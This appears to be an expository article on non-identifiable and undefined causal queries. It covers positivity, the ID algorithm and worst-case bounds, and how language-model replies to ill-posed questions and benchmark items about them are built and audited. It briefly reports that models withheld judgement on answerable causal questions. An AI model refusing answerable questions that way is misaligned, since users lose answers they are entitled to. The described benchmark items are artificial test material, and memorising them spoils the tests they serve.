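Since r is a proportion, it is between 0 and 1. If no severe patient would recover, the answer is 0.56, and if all of them would, it is 0.86. The range is 0.3 wide because 30 per cent of the patients belong to the group that never received the drug. More records from the same hospital would not narrow the range.

The hospital's data violate positivity, also called overlap, the condition that every relevant group has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. The question is a non-identifiable query, meaning that it has an answer in the true model but the data and assumptions do not determine that answer.

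This case also involves division by zero, but in a different place from the lamp question. The recovery rate among severe patients who took the drug comes out as 0/0, because there are no such patients. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) notes that violations of positivity can make some of the distributions used in such calculations ill-defined for this reason. But the original question is what would happen if the severe patients took the drug. The evidence that a patient is severe has probability 0.3, and the intervention replaces the doctors' rule.

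By contrast, suppose we ask how many of the severe patients who took the drug would have recovered without it. If the model includes the doctors' rule, this query is undefined because no severe patient could have taken the drug.

A range can be enough to answer a practical question. Suppose half of the mild patients and a fifth of the severe patients recover without the drug. If nobody took it, the overall recovery rate would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. Giving the drug to everyone would raise the rate by between 0.15 and 0.45, so the drug helps on average even in the worst case. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops this method, which splits a population into a part whose effect the data determine and a part that needs worst-case bounds. The combined range can exclude zero if the second part is small enough relative to the effect in the first.

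Further assumptions can narrow the range. If severe patients given the drug would recover no more often than mild patients given it, r is at most 0.8, and the upper limit falls from 0.86 to 0.80. For treatments given in different doses, one might assume that similar doses have similar effects. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) makes such a smoothness assumption, limiting how quickly the average outcome can change.

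The paper also distinguishes structural violations of positivity from practical ones. The doctors' rule is a structural violation, because severe patients have no chance of receiving the drug. If doctors gave it to a few of them, the violation would be practical. The data would then determine an answer in principle, but an estimate based on so few patients could be unreliable. The paper's method deliberately reports a range in such cases too.

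### Different models behind the same data

Data can include both treated and untreated cases and still leave the effect of the treatment open. Let U be a fair coin toss that nobody observes, with the value 0 or 1, and let X = U. Now consider two models of a third variable, Y:

- Model A: Y = U
- Model B: Y = X

In both models, X and Y are both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half, so no amount of observational data on X and Y could distinguish the models. But suppose someone sets X to 1. In model A, Y still follows the coin, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5. In model B, Y follows X, so the probability is 1.

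This proves that the query is non-identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl state the general principle that if two models both fit everything we know but yield different answers to a query, what we know does not determine the answer.

The example also works without a perfect match between X and Y. Formal definitions often require every combination of observed values to have a positive probability, a condition that *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) calls strict positivity. We can satisfy this condition by adding a 1 per cent chance that Y takes the opposite value. The two models still produce identical data, but their answers are now 0.5 and 0.99.

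#### What the ID algorithm decides

Shpitser and Pearl's ID algorithm, published in 2006, tests whether observational data can determine the effect of an intervention. It takes a query and a causal graph that shows which variables may share hidden causes, and returns either a formula for the effect that uses only the probabilities of observed variables, or FAIL.

For the coin example, suppose the graph has an arrow from X to Y and also allows them to share a hidden cause. Both models fit this graph, since the arrow has no effect in model A and the hidden cause does not influence Y directly in model B. The algorithm returns FAIL. Using the same data, if we also assume that X and Y share no hidden cause, it returns P(Y=1 | X=1), which is 1. If we assume instead that X does not affect Y, it returns P(Y=1), which is 0.5.

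FAIL means that no other method could calculate the effect from the same graph and observational data. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) explains that the algorithm also returns a "hedge", a pattern in the graph that proves the effect is non-identifiable. However, *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023) gives an example in which a published shortcut, which looks for hedges in parts of a query, classifies an identifiable effect as non-identifiable.

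A formula from the algorithm does not guarantee an answer either. According to *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), a FAIL result is valid even under strict positivity, but a formula is valid only if certain probabilities are greater than zero. In the hospital example, if severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, the algorithm returns a formula that averages the recovery rates of treated mild and treated severe patients. No severe patients were treated, so the formula cannot be evaluated.

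Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm that these rules, together with ordinary probability, are enough to find every identifiable effect in the setting that the ID algorithm covers. But they give an example in which the distributions of three pairs of variables determine the distribution of another pair, and the rules cannot derive it. So when researchers have several partial data sets, failing to find a formula with the do-calculus does not always prove that a query is non-identifiable.

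#### What bounds and experiments can add

The data in the coin example still put bounds on the answer. In half of all cases, X is already 1 and Y is 1, so setting X to 1 changes nothing. In the other half, X is 0, and we cannot tell from the data what Y would be if X were 1. The probability that Y would be 1 if X were set to 1 is therefore between 0.5 and 1. Models A and B give these two extremes.

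These are the economist Charles Manski's worst-case bounds. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a study of hospital care, uses them because they need very few assumptions. In general, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is at least P(X=1, Y=1) and at most P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0).

The same reasoning puts P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) between 0 and 0.5. The effect of changing X from 0 to 1 is the difference between the two probabilities, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, worst-case bounds on an effect are always one unit wide and include zero, so without further assumptions they cannot show whether a treatment helps or harms. The hospital data were more informative because we assumed that treated and untreated patients with the same severity were comparable.

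An experiment would settle the coin question. If researchers set X by tossing a separate coin, then among the cases where X = 1, Y will be 1 in half of them under model A and in all of them under model B.

Some counterfactual questions cannbe answered even with data from a perfect experiment. Bongers and colleagues give an example from the statistician Philip Dawid in which each patient has one outcome with treatment and another without it. Across patients, both outcomes follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between them. We observe an untreated patient's outcome and ask what it would have been with treatment. If ρ is 0, the observed outcome gives no information about the other one, and if ρ is 1, it determines the other exactly. A randomised trial reveals both bell curves but not ρ, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

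Other counterfactuals can be answered from ordinary data. Tikka asks how likely a job applicant would have been to get the job with a different level of education, given the work experience they would then have had. If no hidden factors link education, experience and hiring, the answer is the hiring rate among applicants with that education and experience.

### One label for different problems

The hospital and coin questions have answers in the true model, but those answers are hard to find. A question that involves looped equations, a vague intervention or a nonexistent outcome may have no single answer, even for someone who knows the whole model. Published tests of language models often group all of these questions as "ill-posed" or "unanswerable".

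AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer as posed. It combines 20 datasets from many fields, not only causal reasoning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that these datasets cover six reasons why a question may be unanswerable, but that the benchmark classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable.

Other benchmarks, such as *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), test a narrower ability. *CausalDS* generates data-analysis tasks from artificial causal models, and the correct response is to abstain when the causal graph does not identify the effect in question. It uses the software library DoWhy to decide this for average treatment effects and an implementation of the ID* and IDC* algorithms for counterfactuals. Leban, Saarinen and Sun built the causal models, so they could calculate the true effect even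 when the correct response is to abstain. A high score is therefore evidence that a language model recognises non-identifiable effects, but not that it would notice that a question about the quality of life of someone who has died is ill-posed.

The cases differ in what a person would need to add to get an answer:

| Case | What is missing | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The equations have no solution, or several | A unique value for each variable | A description of how the loop behaves over time, with starting values if needed |
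| The intervention is vague | Which change to make, and what stays the same | A specific procedure, or a model that contains the variable to be changed |
| The outcome does not exist for some people | A value to compare | Considering only people who have the outcome either way, or specifying how to count the others |
| The data lack a needed group | Outcomes for that group under the treatment | Data on treated members of the group, or assumptions about them; otherwise, bounds |
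| Different models fit the same data | Knowledge of which causal model is true | An experiment, where one can settle the query, or justified causal assumptions; otherwise, bounds |

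## What a good reply to an ill-posed question contains

Suppose a user describes the lamp model to a language model, reports that the switch is on and the lamp is dark, and asks for the probability that the lamp would have been on if the switch had been off. No number is correct, because the evidence is impossible under the lamp model. Several replies are still possible, and some are much more useful than others.

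A bare "0.2" is the worst of these replies. It is correct if someone misread the lamp, but the reply leaves out that condition. The bulb may instead have burnt out, in which case the answer is 0.

"I don't know" avoids giving a misleading number but suggests that an answer exists, so the user might waste time collecting more data about the lamp.

A reply of "Undefined" is correct, but the user can't tell from it which part of the question to fix, and someone marking it can't tell whether the language model found the contradiction or uses the word for every awkward question. Adding the reason, as in "Undefined, because in this model the lamp is always lit when the switch is on", solves both problems. The user can quickly check that reason against the description.

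A clarifying question, such as "Are you sure the lamp was dark?", identifies the faulty part of the original question, but it doesn't explain what is wrong and is useless if nobody is there to respond.

The fullest reply explains what conflict leaves the question without an answer as it stands, then answers each plausible repaired version. After the explanation, it might continue: "If someone misread the lamp, the probability is 0.2. If someone misread the switch, it is 0, because with the switch off, the lamp is dark only when the battery is flat. If the bulb has failed, which your model doesn't allow for, it is also 0."

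### Questions with false presuppositions

Philosophers of language explain such questions in terms of presupposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer because it denies that presupposition. Most theorists do not count corrective answers as direct answers, which answer exactly what the speaker asked.

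The lamp question presupposes that the two reported observations can occur together. The reply "Undefined, because the lamp is always lit when the switch is on" corrects that presupposition, and it is a good answer even though it isn't a number between 0 and 1.

Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1970s, when they were building programs to answer typed English questions from a database. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, Kaplan imagines a user who asks such a program which students failed a course in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed ("No"), then how many people passed ("Zero"), and only then whether the course was offered that term, which it was not. Kaplan calls such replies "stonewalling". They are literally correct, but they implicitly confirm the user's false assumption that the course was offered by leaving it uncorrected.

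Kaplan's program, CO-OP, tested the parts of a question separately whenever a search came back empty. When asked which students got Fs in linguistics courses, it could check whether the database contained any linguistics courses. If it didn't, CO-OP would report that instead of replying "None".

The same method can locate the fault in impossible evidence. In the lamp model, the switch is on with probability 0.5 and the lamp is dark with probability 0.4, so each observation is possible by itself. Only their combination has probability zero, so a good reply identifies the combination as the fault. If the user also reports a charged battery, that report conflicts with the dark lamp too, because a charged battery also guarantees light. Correcting the report about the lamp would then resolve both conflicts, but correcting only the report about the switch would leave the evidence impossible.

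### False, or neither true nor false

Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about statements with false presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* entry traces the dispute to the sentence "The king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that it is false, because France has no king. Peter Strawson, following Gottlob Frege, replied in 1950 that it is neither true nor false.

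In 1964 Strawson partly retreated, accepting that "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" is naturally called false. He attributed this to the sentence being about the exhibition, whereas "The king of France is bald" is about the king. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* broadly supports a different explanation, by Kai von Fintel: people reject some of these sentences as false because they contain another untruth that doesn't depend on there being no king.

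An evaluator should mark any number given for the lamp wrong, whether they follow Russell or Strawson. "The probability that the lamp would have been on is 0.2" presupposes that there is such a probability. Without one, the statement is false on Russell's approach and has no truth value on Strawson's original approach, and the same holds for 0, 0.7 or any other number.

We can't get a number from Russell's view by giving false statements a probability of 0. There was no occasion when the switch was on and the lamp was dark, so the statement that the lamp would have been lit on that occasion with the switch off is false. The statement that the lamp would have been dark is false for the same reason. Both would get probability 0, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

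### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

The philosophical debate about counterfactual conditionals with an impossible antecedent, or "if" part, looks even closer to the lamp question. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* begins with two examples: if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish.

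Both conditionals are true on the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed. A counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours where the "if" part holds. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is trivially true whatever follows the "then", as *Williamson on Counterpossibles* explains. Stalnaker's version used an "absurd world", which Mandelkern (2018) describes as one where every sentence is true.

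Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, rejects the idea that everything follows from an impossibility. In a well-known example based on that work, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, which is impossible. It sounds true that sick children in remote South American mountains would not have cared if he had, and false that they would have. Nolan also points out that mathematicians who disagree about an axiom of set theory can each work out what would be true if the other were right. If mathematical truths are necessary, at least one of them is reasoning sensibly about something impossible. Nolan therefore adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that some conditionals about impossibilities can be true and others false.

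Williamson defends the standard account by arguing that whether a conditional is true should depend only on which of the worlds that satisfy its "if" part also satisfy its "then" part. No world satisfies an impossible "if" part, so all conditionals with impossible "if" parts must have the same truth value. One of them is "if A were so, A would be so", which is surely true, so they are all true. Williamson thinks examples like the one about Hobbes mislead us because we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that sometimes fails.

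Neither side of this debate provides an answer for the lamp, because the lamp question has a possible antecedent and impossible evidence. The switch is off with probability 0.5. Supposing it off contradicts what the user observed, but Williamson distinguishes that kind of conflict from impossibility. The antecedent of "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" contradicts something we know, yet the universe could have been lifeless, and the conditional is simply false.

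We could move the evidence into the "if" part and ask what would be true if the lamp were dark with its switch on. On the standard account, such a lamp would have been both lit and dark had the switch been off. If we treat both outcomes as certain, their probabilities add up to 2. Nolan's approach allows one to be true and the other false, but someone first has to decide whether a failed bulb or a mistaken observer is the smallest departure from the model. The lamp question had two different limits because of this same choice between repairs.

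A structural causal model allows one consistent version of the question, in which an intervention sets the switch to on and the lamp to dark. This is possible because the intervention replaces the lamp's equation, which otherwise never gives a dark lamp when the switch is on. The battery is still charged with probability 0.2. A reply that gave this number by turning the observation into an intervention without explanation would be answering a different question.

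### Two published standards

Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5K*, present a benchmark of more than 5,000 cases about causal claims. Where the evidence does not settle a claim, they expect a "Wise Refusal", which has three parts:

- identifying the threat to the claim, such as a hidden common cause
- asking the "pivotal question", whose answer would resolve the matter
- declining to endorse the claim

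A model that correctly diagnoses the problem but still concludes that the evidence suggests X causes Y has failed.

Geng and colleagues also instructed the people checking their cases that a model refusal must give the conclusion that would follow under each interpretation, and that it can't say "more research is needed" without specifics. The pivotal question must be answerable in principle, and its possible answers should lead to opposite conclusions. "Is there a confounder?" is too vague, but a reply could ask whether patients started exercising before or after their diagnosis.

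Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, sets a similar standard for cases where the evidence shows only a correlation. "Causal Caution" means admitting that the evidence doesn't establish causation, naming the specific obstacle, and proposing further checks, such as an experiment. Okumura scores replies from 0 to 3 and requires at least 2, which a reply gets for naming a specific alternative explanation. A polite warning such as "please consider carefully" gets only 1. Okumura regards this caution as separate from skill at causal reasoning and logically prior to it, because deciding whether the evidence supports any causal conclusion comes before working out which one.

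Both standards work for non-identifiable queries. In the earlier hospital example, the obstacle is that no severe patients received the drug, and the pivotal question is how many severe patients would recover with it. A good reply declines to give a single recovery rate, gives the range 0.56 to 0.86, and suggests a trial in severe patients.

Okumura's scale suits undefined queries less well than the advice it was designed to judge, which is based on correlations in business data. The lamp evidence contradicts the model, so the problem is not a lack of evidence. No experiment on lamps that obey the model would ever produce a dark lamp with its switch on. A reply that recommended a randomised comparison could therefore score 3 on the scale and still be wrong, which is a reason not to use the scale unchanged for undefined queries.

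The pivotal question, "Was the lamp really dark?", can be answered but has a similar problem. If the answer is yes, the original question is still undefined, and if it is no, the user has a new question. It is more useful to ask about the model itself, for instance whether bulbs can fail and how often they fail compared with how often the lamp is misread. If those are the only two faults, their ratio determines the answer. That ratio could come from records of real lamps, but not from data generated by the original model.

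Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, uses the term "Wise Refusal" more broadly, to mean correctly abstaining on ill-posed cases. The expected label is AMBIGUOUS for association and intervention queries and CONDITIONAL for counterfactual ones. Neither label distinguishes a question with no answer from one whose answer is unknown.

### Which reply suits which user

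For a user who wants a number, the best reply usually names the conflict and answers the repaired versions of the question, because each has a numerical answer. If there is room for only one answer, the reply should state the assumption behind it, as in "0.2, assuming that someone misread the lamp". A clarifying question works better in a conversation where the repairs lead to different answers and the user probably knows which repair applies.

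A reply doesn't need to ask the user for clarification when the likely explanations all give the same answer. For example, if the user is certain that the lamp was dark, then either someone misread the switch or the bulb has failed, barring a more unusual fault in the wiring. The answer is 0 in both cases.

A user who wants an explanation, such as a student checking an exercise, mainly needs to know why the question is ill-posed. The reply can name the two observations and the equation that rules them out in one sentence, and show in another that the calculation ends in 0/0. A list of possible electrical faults would distract from this.

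A machine-readable field needs more care, because the program that reads it will process whatever number it finds. A 0 would mean that the lamp would certainly have been dark, and a 0.5 would look like an ordinary probability. The value should therefore be empty, with the explanation in separate fields:

| Field | Content for the lamp question |
|---|---|
| Value | empty |
| Status | undefined |
| Reason | S=1 and L=0 cannot occur together |

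The status should distinguish "undefined" from "non-identifiable" and from "unknown to the model", because each needs a different next step. An undefined query should go back to whoever wrote it. For a non-identifiable query, the program could calculate bounds or request more data, and for an answer unknown to the model, it could consult a better source. JSON, a common format for such output, has no "NaN" value, so the empty value would be "null". If the field accepts only numbers, the program should report an error.

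Chang's most detailed output format has a similar structure. It requires a model to specify what additional evidence would change its label, and to end with a label that matches its reasoning. For an undefined query, it would be better to require the model to specify which statement in the question has to change, instead of what evidence would change its label.

### Should the model guess what the user meant?

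People routinely repair each other's questions without comment, so one could argue that a charitable listener would work out what the user meant and answer that. Linguists call this habit "accommodation". If a speaker mentions Fred's sister, listeners who didn't know Fred had one add her to what they know. Lauri Karttunen wrote in 1974 that a listener is "entitled and expected" to extend the context in this way.

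But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, accommodation works only when the new information is uncontentious and fits with what the listener already accepts. The dark lamp contradicts the description the user has just given, so the listener has to drop an assumption instead of adding one. There are several assumptions the listener could drop, and the answer depends on which one it is.

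Guessing is reasonable when only one repair is plausible. If a user writes that the switch is on with probability 0.5 and off with probability 0.05, the second figure is almost certainly a typo for 0.5. Even then, the reply should briefly mention the correction. Kaplan's point about confirming false beliefs applies here too. If the lamp is real and is dark with its switch on, the user's model of it is wrong, which probably matters more than the hypothetical question. A user who receives only "0.2" will keep relying on that model.

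### Is abstention unhelpful?

Abstention can be unhelpful. Geng et al. and Chang both found language models withholding judgement on causal questions that have a definite answer. A user who asks the ordinary lamp question should get the answer 0.2, without a discussion of burnt-out bulbs.

A reply to an ill-posed question can help the user without giving the requested number. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, a project on question-answering systems, reports that cooperative replies in natural dialogue typically do several things together, such as answering a question, identifying a misconception, and describing and justifying an alternative course of action. In Kaplan's example, a program that explained at once that the course had not run would have saved the user three further questions.

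A reply can also offer too many repairs. Different combinations of faults can give the lamp any probability from 0 to 1, so a complete list of repairs would be useless. A better reply gives the two or three most plausible repairs and merges those that lead to the same answer. The same approach works for vague interventions. Asked about the obese man's risk of dying if he were not obese, a model could reply that it would be 6 per cent if he lost the weight through exercise and 13 per cent if he had surgery, and ask which he is considering.

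## How test questions without an answer are built

To test whether a language model gives replies like these, an evaluator needs questions that certainly have no answer and similar questions that certainly have one. Real conversations are a poor source because people rarely state their whole causal model. It is easier to start with a causal model and derive the questions from it.

### Building a matched pair

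A matched pair consists of an ill-posed query and an answerable one that differ in a single detail. For impossible evidence, an evaluator can build one in seven steps:

1. Sample a small model in which each variable has a few possible values and some equations are deterministic.
2. List every combination of values that has a positive probability.
3. Choose evidence that matches none of these combinations.
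4. Confirm that the probability of the evidence is exactly zero.
5. Change one observed value so that the evidence becomes possible, and calculate the answer.
6. Put both queries into words.
7. Translate the words back into equations and check that the model is still the same.

Some of the model's equations must be deterministic, because otherwise every outcome would be possible. If the lamp lit only 99 per cent of the time when its switch was on, a dark lamp would be rare but possible.

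The lamp model has three variables with two values each, which makes eight combinations, but only the four that come from its background states can occur.

The evidence in a question usually covers only some of the variables, so it is easy to choose it wrongly. A switch that is on, a flat battery and a dark lamp cannot occur together, but if the question leaves out the switch, the flat battery and dark lamp together have probability 0.4. The evaluator must check only the facts stated in the question against the list of possible combinations. No listed combination has the switch on and the lamp off, so P(S=1, L=0) is 0 and a query with that evidence has no answer.

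Listing every background state can confirm that none fits the evidence. This is quick for small models, since ten variables with two values each have only 1,024 combinations. For much larger models, a logic solver may be able to prove the same thing. A simulation cannot confirm it, because evidence that never appears in a simulation may be rare rather than impossible.

Changing the lamp from off to on makes the evidence possible, and the answer is again 0.2. Changing the switch instead would also make the evidence possible, but the question would then need no counterfactual reasoning, because it would be about what would have happened with the switch off on an occasion when it was off.

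Someone who ignores the observations also gets 0.2, so it is better to add to both questions the observation that the battery was flat. The answer to the answerable question then becomes 0, because nothing would have lit the lamp, and the other question is still undefined.

In words, the undefined question might read:

> A switch is on with probability 0.5. Independently, a battery is charged with probability 0.2. The lamp is on if the switch is on or the battery is charged, and otherwise it is off. Nothing else affects the lamp. One evening the switch was on, the battery was flat and the lamp was off. What is the probability that the lamp would have been on that evening if the switch had been off?

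Its twin has "the lamp was on" in the second-last sentence. The sentence "Nothing else affects the lamp" is needed because without it a reader could reasonably suppose the bulb had burnt out. For the same reason, questions in CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 causal questions that Jin and colleagues published in 2023, include an instruction to imagine a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships".

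### Checking that the words kept the model

Small changes in wording can change whether a question is labelled as having an answer. Suppose a question gives as evidence that a lamp did not light. If the text says the lamp always lights, that evidence is impossible and the query is undefined. Changing "always" to "usually" makes the evidence possible. Rounding can make an answerable question look unanswerable: if the lamp lights with probability 0.997 and the text gives two decimal places, the reader sees 1.00.

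*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a system that generates causal models as computer programs. A language model puts each program into plain English. To catch any changes this introduces, the system translates the English back into code and checks that the code behaves like the original program.

A mismatch can occur even when the English is correct. When Astorga and colleagues had a small language model rebuild known causal models from their descriptions, its best success rates ranged from 52 to 84 out of 100 attempts. The safest policy is to discard any pair that fails the check, since generating another takes little effort. For undefined queries, the check should compare the lists of possible combinations as well as the probabilities.

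An example from Dai and colleagues shows why the check is worth making. Their question generator, UniCo, uses language models to turn numerical models into stories, and one of the printed stories is about a dispute between a bishop and the Argentine government. In the numerical model behind it, the government removes the bishop 40 per cent of the time if he does not repeat his remarks, however serious the dispute, and 80 per cent of the time if he repeats them in a quiet dispute.

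For quiet disputes, the story gives a probability of 40 per cent "regardless of whether he [the bishop] doubles down or not", then 80 per cent if he doubles down. Taken literally, this gives the same case two probabilities, though a reader can guess that the second overrides the first. One accompanying question compares public opinion when the bishop repeats his remarks and when he doesn't. The difference is −0.093 with the 80 per cent figure and −0.080 with the 40 per cent figure.

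### Keeping clues out of the questions

In the lamp pair, a dark lamp appears only in the undefined question. A language model could get both questions right by abstaining whenever the lamp is dark, without working anything out. A second pair with the opposite rule removes this clue. Suppose that the lamp is off if the switch is on or the battery is charged, and otherwise on. Leaving out the battery observation to keep the table short, the two pairs are:

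| What a switch that is on does | Observed | P(E) | Chance that the lamp would be on with the switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lights the lamp | Switch on, lamp on | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always lights the lamp | Switch on, lamp off | 0 | undefined |
| Always darkens the lamp | Switch on, lamp on | 0 | undefined |
| Always darkens the lamp | Switch on, lamp off | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each rule and each observation now appears once in an undefined question and once in an answerable one, so a model has to consider the rule and the observation together to tell whether a question is answerable.

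A switch that darkens a lamp is strange, and invented names avoid the strangeness. They also stop a language model from relying on what it knows about real lamps, such as that bulbs burn out. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, use names like "Ziklo" in 1,200 counterfactual questions for this reason. (They also use "Kelp", which is a real word.)

Invented names make a test less realistic, because real users ask about things like lamps and patients. A good test would include each pair once with invented names and once with real ones, and keep the equations the same. Astorga and colleagues tested language models on causal models with nonsense names and on others with medical names, but the equations also differed, so their results don't isolate the effect of the names.

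#### How hard the conflict is to find

Chen and colleagues set the difficulty of their questions by the number of events, from five to nine. For impossible evidence, the number of steps between the conflicting facts matters more. Suppose a switch always lights a lamp, the lit lamp always triggers a light sensor, and the sensor always opens a blind. "The lamp was on and the sensor was not triggered" contradicts one rule directly. "The switch was on and the blind was closed" is also impossible, but finding the conflict takes three steps. Both questions can use the same description of the model, so the text does not have to be longer to require more reasoning.

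The number of facts in a conflict also matters. In the original lamp model, the lamp cannot be on while the switch is off and the battery is flat. Any two of these facts can be true together, so a language model has to combine all three to find the conflict.

#### Length and wording

The two questions in a pair should be equally long, or a model could use length as a clue. Replacing a detail is therefore better than deleting one. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) made linguistics puzzles unanswerable by deleting one example sentence from each. The puzzles had 16 examples on average, so the change in length was small. They contrast this with GSM8K-Abstain, a set of maths problems made unanswerable by removing the entire context. Those questions are much shorter than the originals, and a model might abstain for that reason alone.

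Replacement can also produce non-identifiable queries. In the ordinary lamp question, an evaluator could replace "a battery is charged with probability 0.2" with "a battery weighs 0.2 kilograms". This removes the battery's probability but keeps the number 0.2 and barely changes the question's length.

#### Whether to offer "undefined" as an answer

Including "undefined" as an answer option signals that some questions may have no answer. This makes ill-posed questions easier to identify, but it may also lead the model to choose "undefined" for answerable ones. Leaving the option out tests whether the model identifies the problem unprompted, which is closer to ordinary use.

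The instructions must at least allow the model to reply that a question has no answer. If they allow only a number, a wrong answer may show only that the model followed the instructions. Listing "no answer" as an option hints that some questions have none. Running the same pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions with and without that option would show how much the hint helps. The option should appear with both questions in a pair, so that its presence doesn't reveal which one has no answer.

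### How existing generators treat impossible evidence

Most generators of causal questions avoid impossible evidence, because every question needs a correct answer for scoring. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a training method that rewards language models for answers a program can check. They draw each probability in their causal models at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so there is zero probability of drawing exactly 0 or 1, and every combination of values is possible. They also draw each observation from the causal model. They instruct the language model to give its final answer as a list of numbers, which leaves no place for "undefined".

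CausalProfiler can generate deterministic equations, so a query could include observed values that could never occur. Panayiotou and colleagues avoid this by taking the observed values from a large simulated dataset. Users can also set the program to keep queries that return "NaN". In one of the paper's examples, a marketing team does this to see which methods flag an impossible query instead of answering it.

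Keeping NaN results does not produce enough impossible counterfactuals, because the evidence still comes from simulated data and so describes something that can happen. Users can specify their own queries instead.

The option is more useful for the effects of interventions within a group. To estimate such an effect, the program carries out the intervention and then selects the cases with the values that define the group. For example, dark lamps occur in the ordinary data with probability 0.4, but an intervention that turns every switch on leaves none, so the program has no cases to average.

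The program estimates its answers from random samples, so it can return NaN even when the evidence is possible. CausalProfiler's analysis tools also estimate the share of impossible combinations by sampling, using a million simulated cases. A combination with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing among them.

Some questions in CauSim have no single answer. Astorga and colleagues count a reply as correct if it matches any outcome with a probability above zero. Suppose the lamp is on, nobody has looked at the switch, and the question is whether the lamp would have been on with the switch off. The probability that it would have been on is one third, so both "on" and "off" would count as correct. The instructions require one value for each variable, so a model cannot reply that both outcomes are possible. This scoring rule makes little difference in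 the main experiments, which focus on questions with only one possible outcome.

CauSim excludes questions with impossible evidence. It takes its evidence from a simulated case and keeps a question only if it has found every possible outcome and there is at least one, whereas impossible evidence would leave no possible outcomes.

Chen and colleagues use only deterministic models, so a small edit could make one of their questions undefined. In one question, Blaf causes Ziklo, either one is enough to cause Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. We are told that Trune occurred and asked whether Lumbo would occur "if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo", which implies that Ziklo did occur. If causes always produce their effects, Ziklo guarantees Trune, so changing the observation to "no Trune" would contradict Ziklo having occurred and make the evidence impossible.

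The dataset has no label for ill-posed questions, because every answer is "yes" or "no". The scoring has a third category, "incomprehensible", for replies that are empty or have no clear meaning. A correct reply of "undefined" would probably be put in that category.

CLadder uses queries that are identifiable by construction, whereas CausalDS deliberately includes non-identifiable ones. Identifiability does not guarantee that the evidence in a question is possible. For CLadder's counterfactual questions with deterministic rules, it is worth listing the combinations the rules allow and checking the evidence against them.

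### Checking the labels

Excluding ill-posed questions by design does not always keep them out. Dai and colleagues took 50 random questions from each of three datasets, including their own, and looked for faults by hand. They counted a wrong answer only if the question had neither of the other faults:

| Dataset | Too little information | Ambiguous | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 2 | 5 | 1 |
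| CaLM | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| UniCo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight faults in 50 CLadder questions is a high rate, but a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 28 per cent. Finding none in 50 UniCo questions is consistent with a rate of up to about 6 per cent, and the contradictory story about the bishop shows that faults do occur.

The paper also prints six faulty questions from CLadder, CaLM and CounterBench. Working through them shows that some of the verdicts are themselves doubtful.

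#### A question with enough information after all

In one CLadder question, jyka affects yupt and yupt affects kwox. The probability of kwox is 3 per cent with or without jyka. The task is to say whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt, and the official answer is "No". Dai and colleagues object that the question gives no probabilities involving yupt, so the effect through yupt is not identifiable.

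But the graph is a simple chain, jyka → yupt → kwox, and the question rules out unmentioned factors. Jyka can affect kwox only through yupt, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect:

P(kwox | jyka) − P(kwox | not jyka) = 0.03 − 0.03 = 0

The missing probabilities would show how strong each link is, but they could not change this result. An effect of zero is not positive, so "No" is correct. A separate objection is that 3 per cent may be a rounded figure, in which case the exact effect could be slightly positive.

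#### A question that depends on what "salary" means

In the CaLM question with the official answer −0.3546, education affects job title and salary, and income affects job title. The probability of a low job title is 0.3018 for people with a high income and 0.6564 for those with a low income. The question is whether people with a high income would have been more likely to have a low job title if their income had been low.

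According to Dai and colleagues, education affects both income and job title, so the question needs probabilities involving education. But the stated graph has an arrow from education to salary and none from education to income. If salary and income are different variables, nothing in the graph affects income. People with a low income then show what would have happened to the others, and the effect of a high income is 0.3018 − 0.6564 = −0.3546, the official answer. (The question as worded asks for a yes or no, and the answer is yes.)

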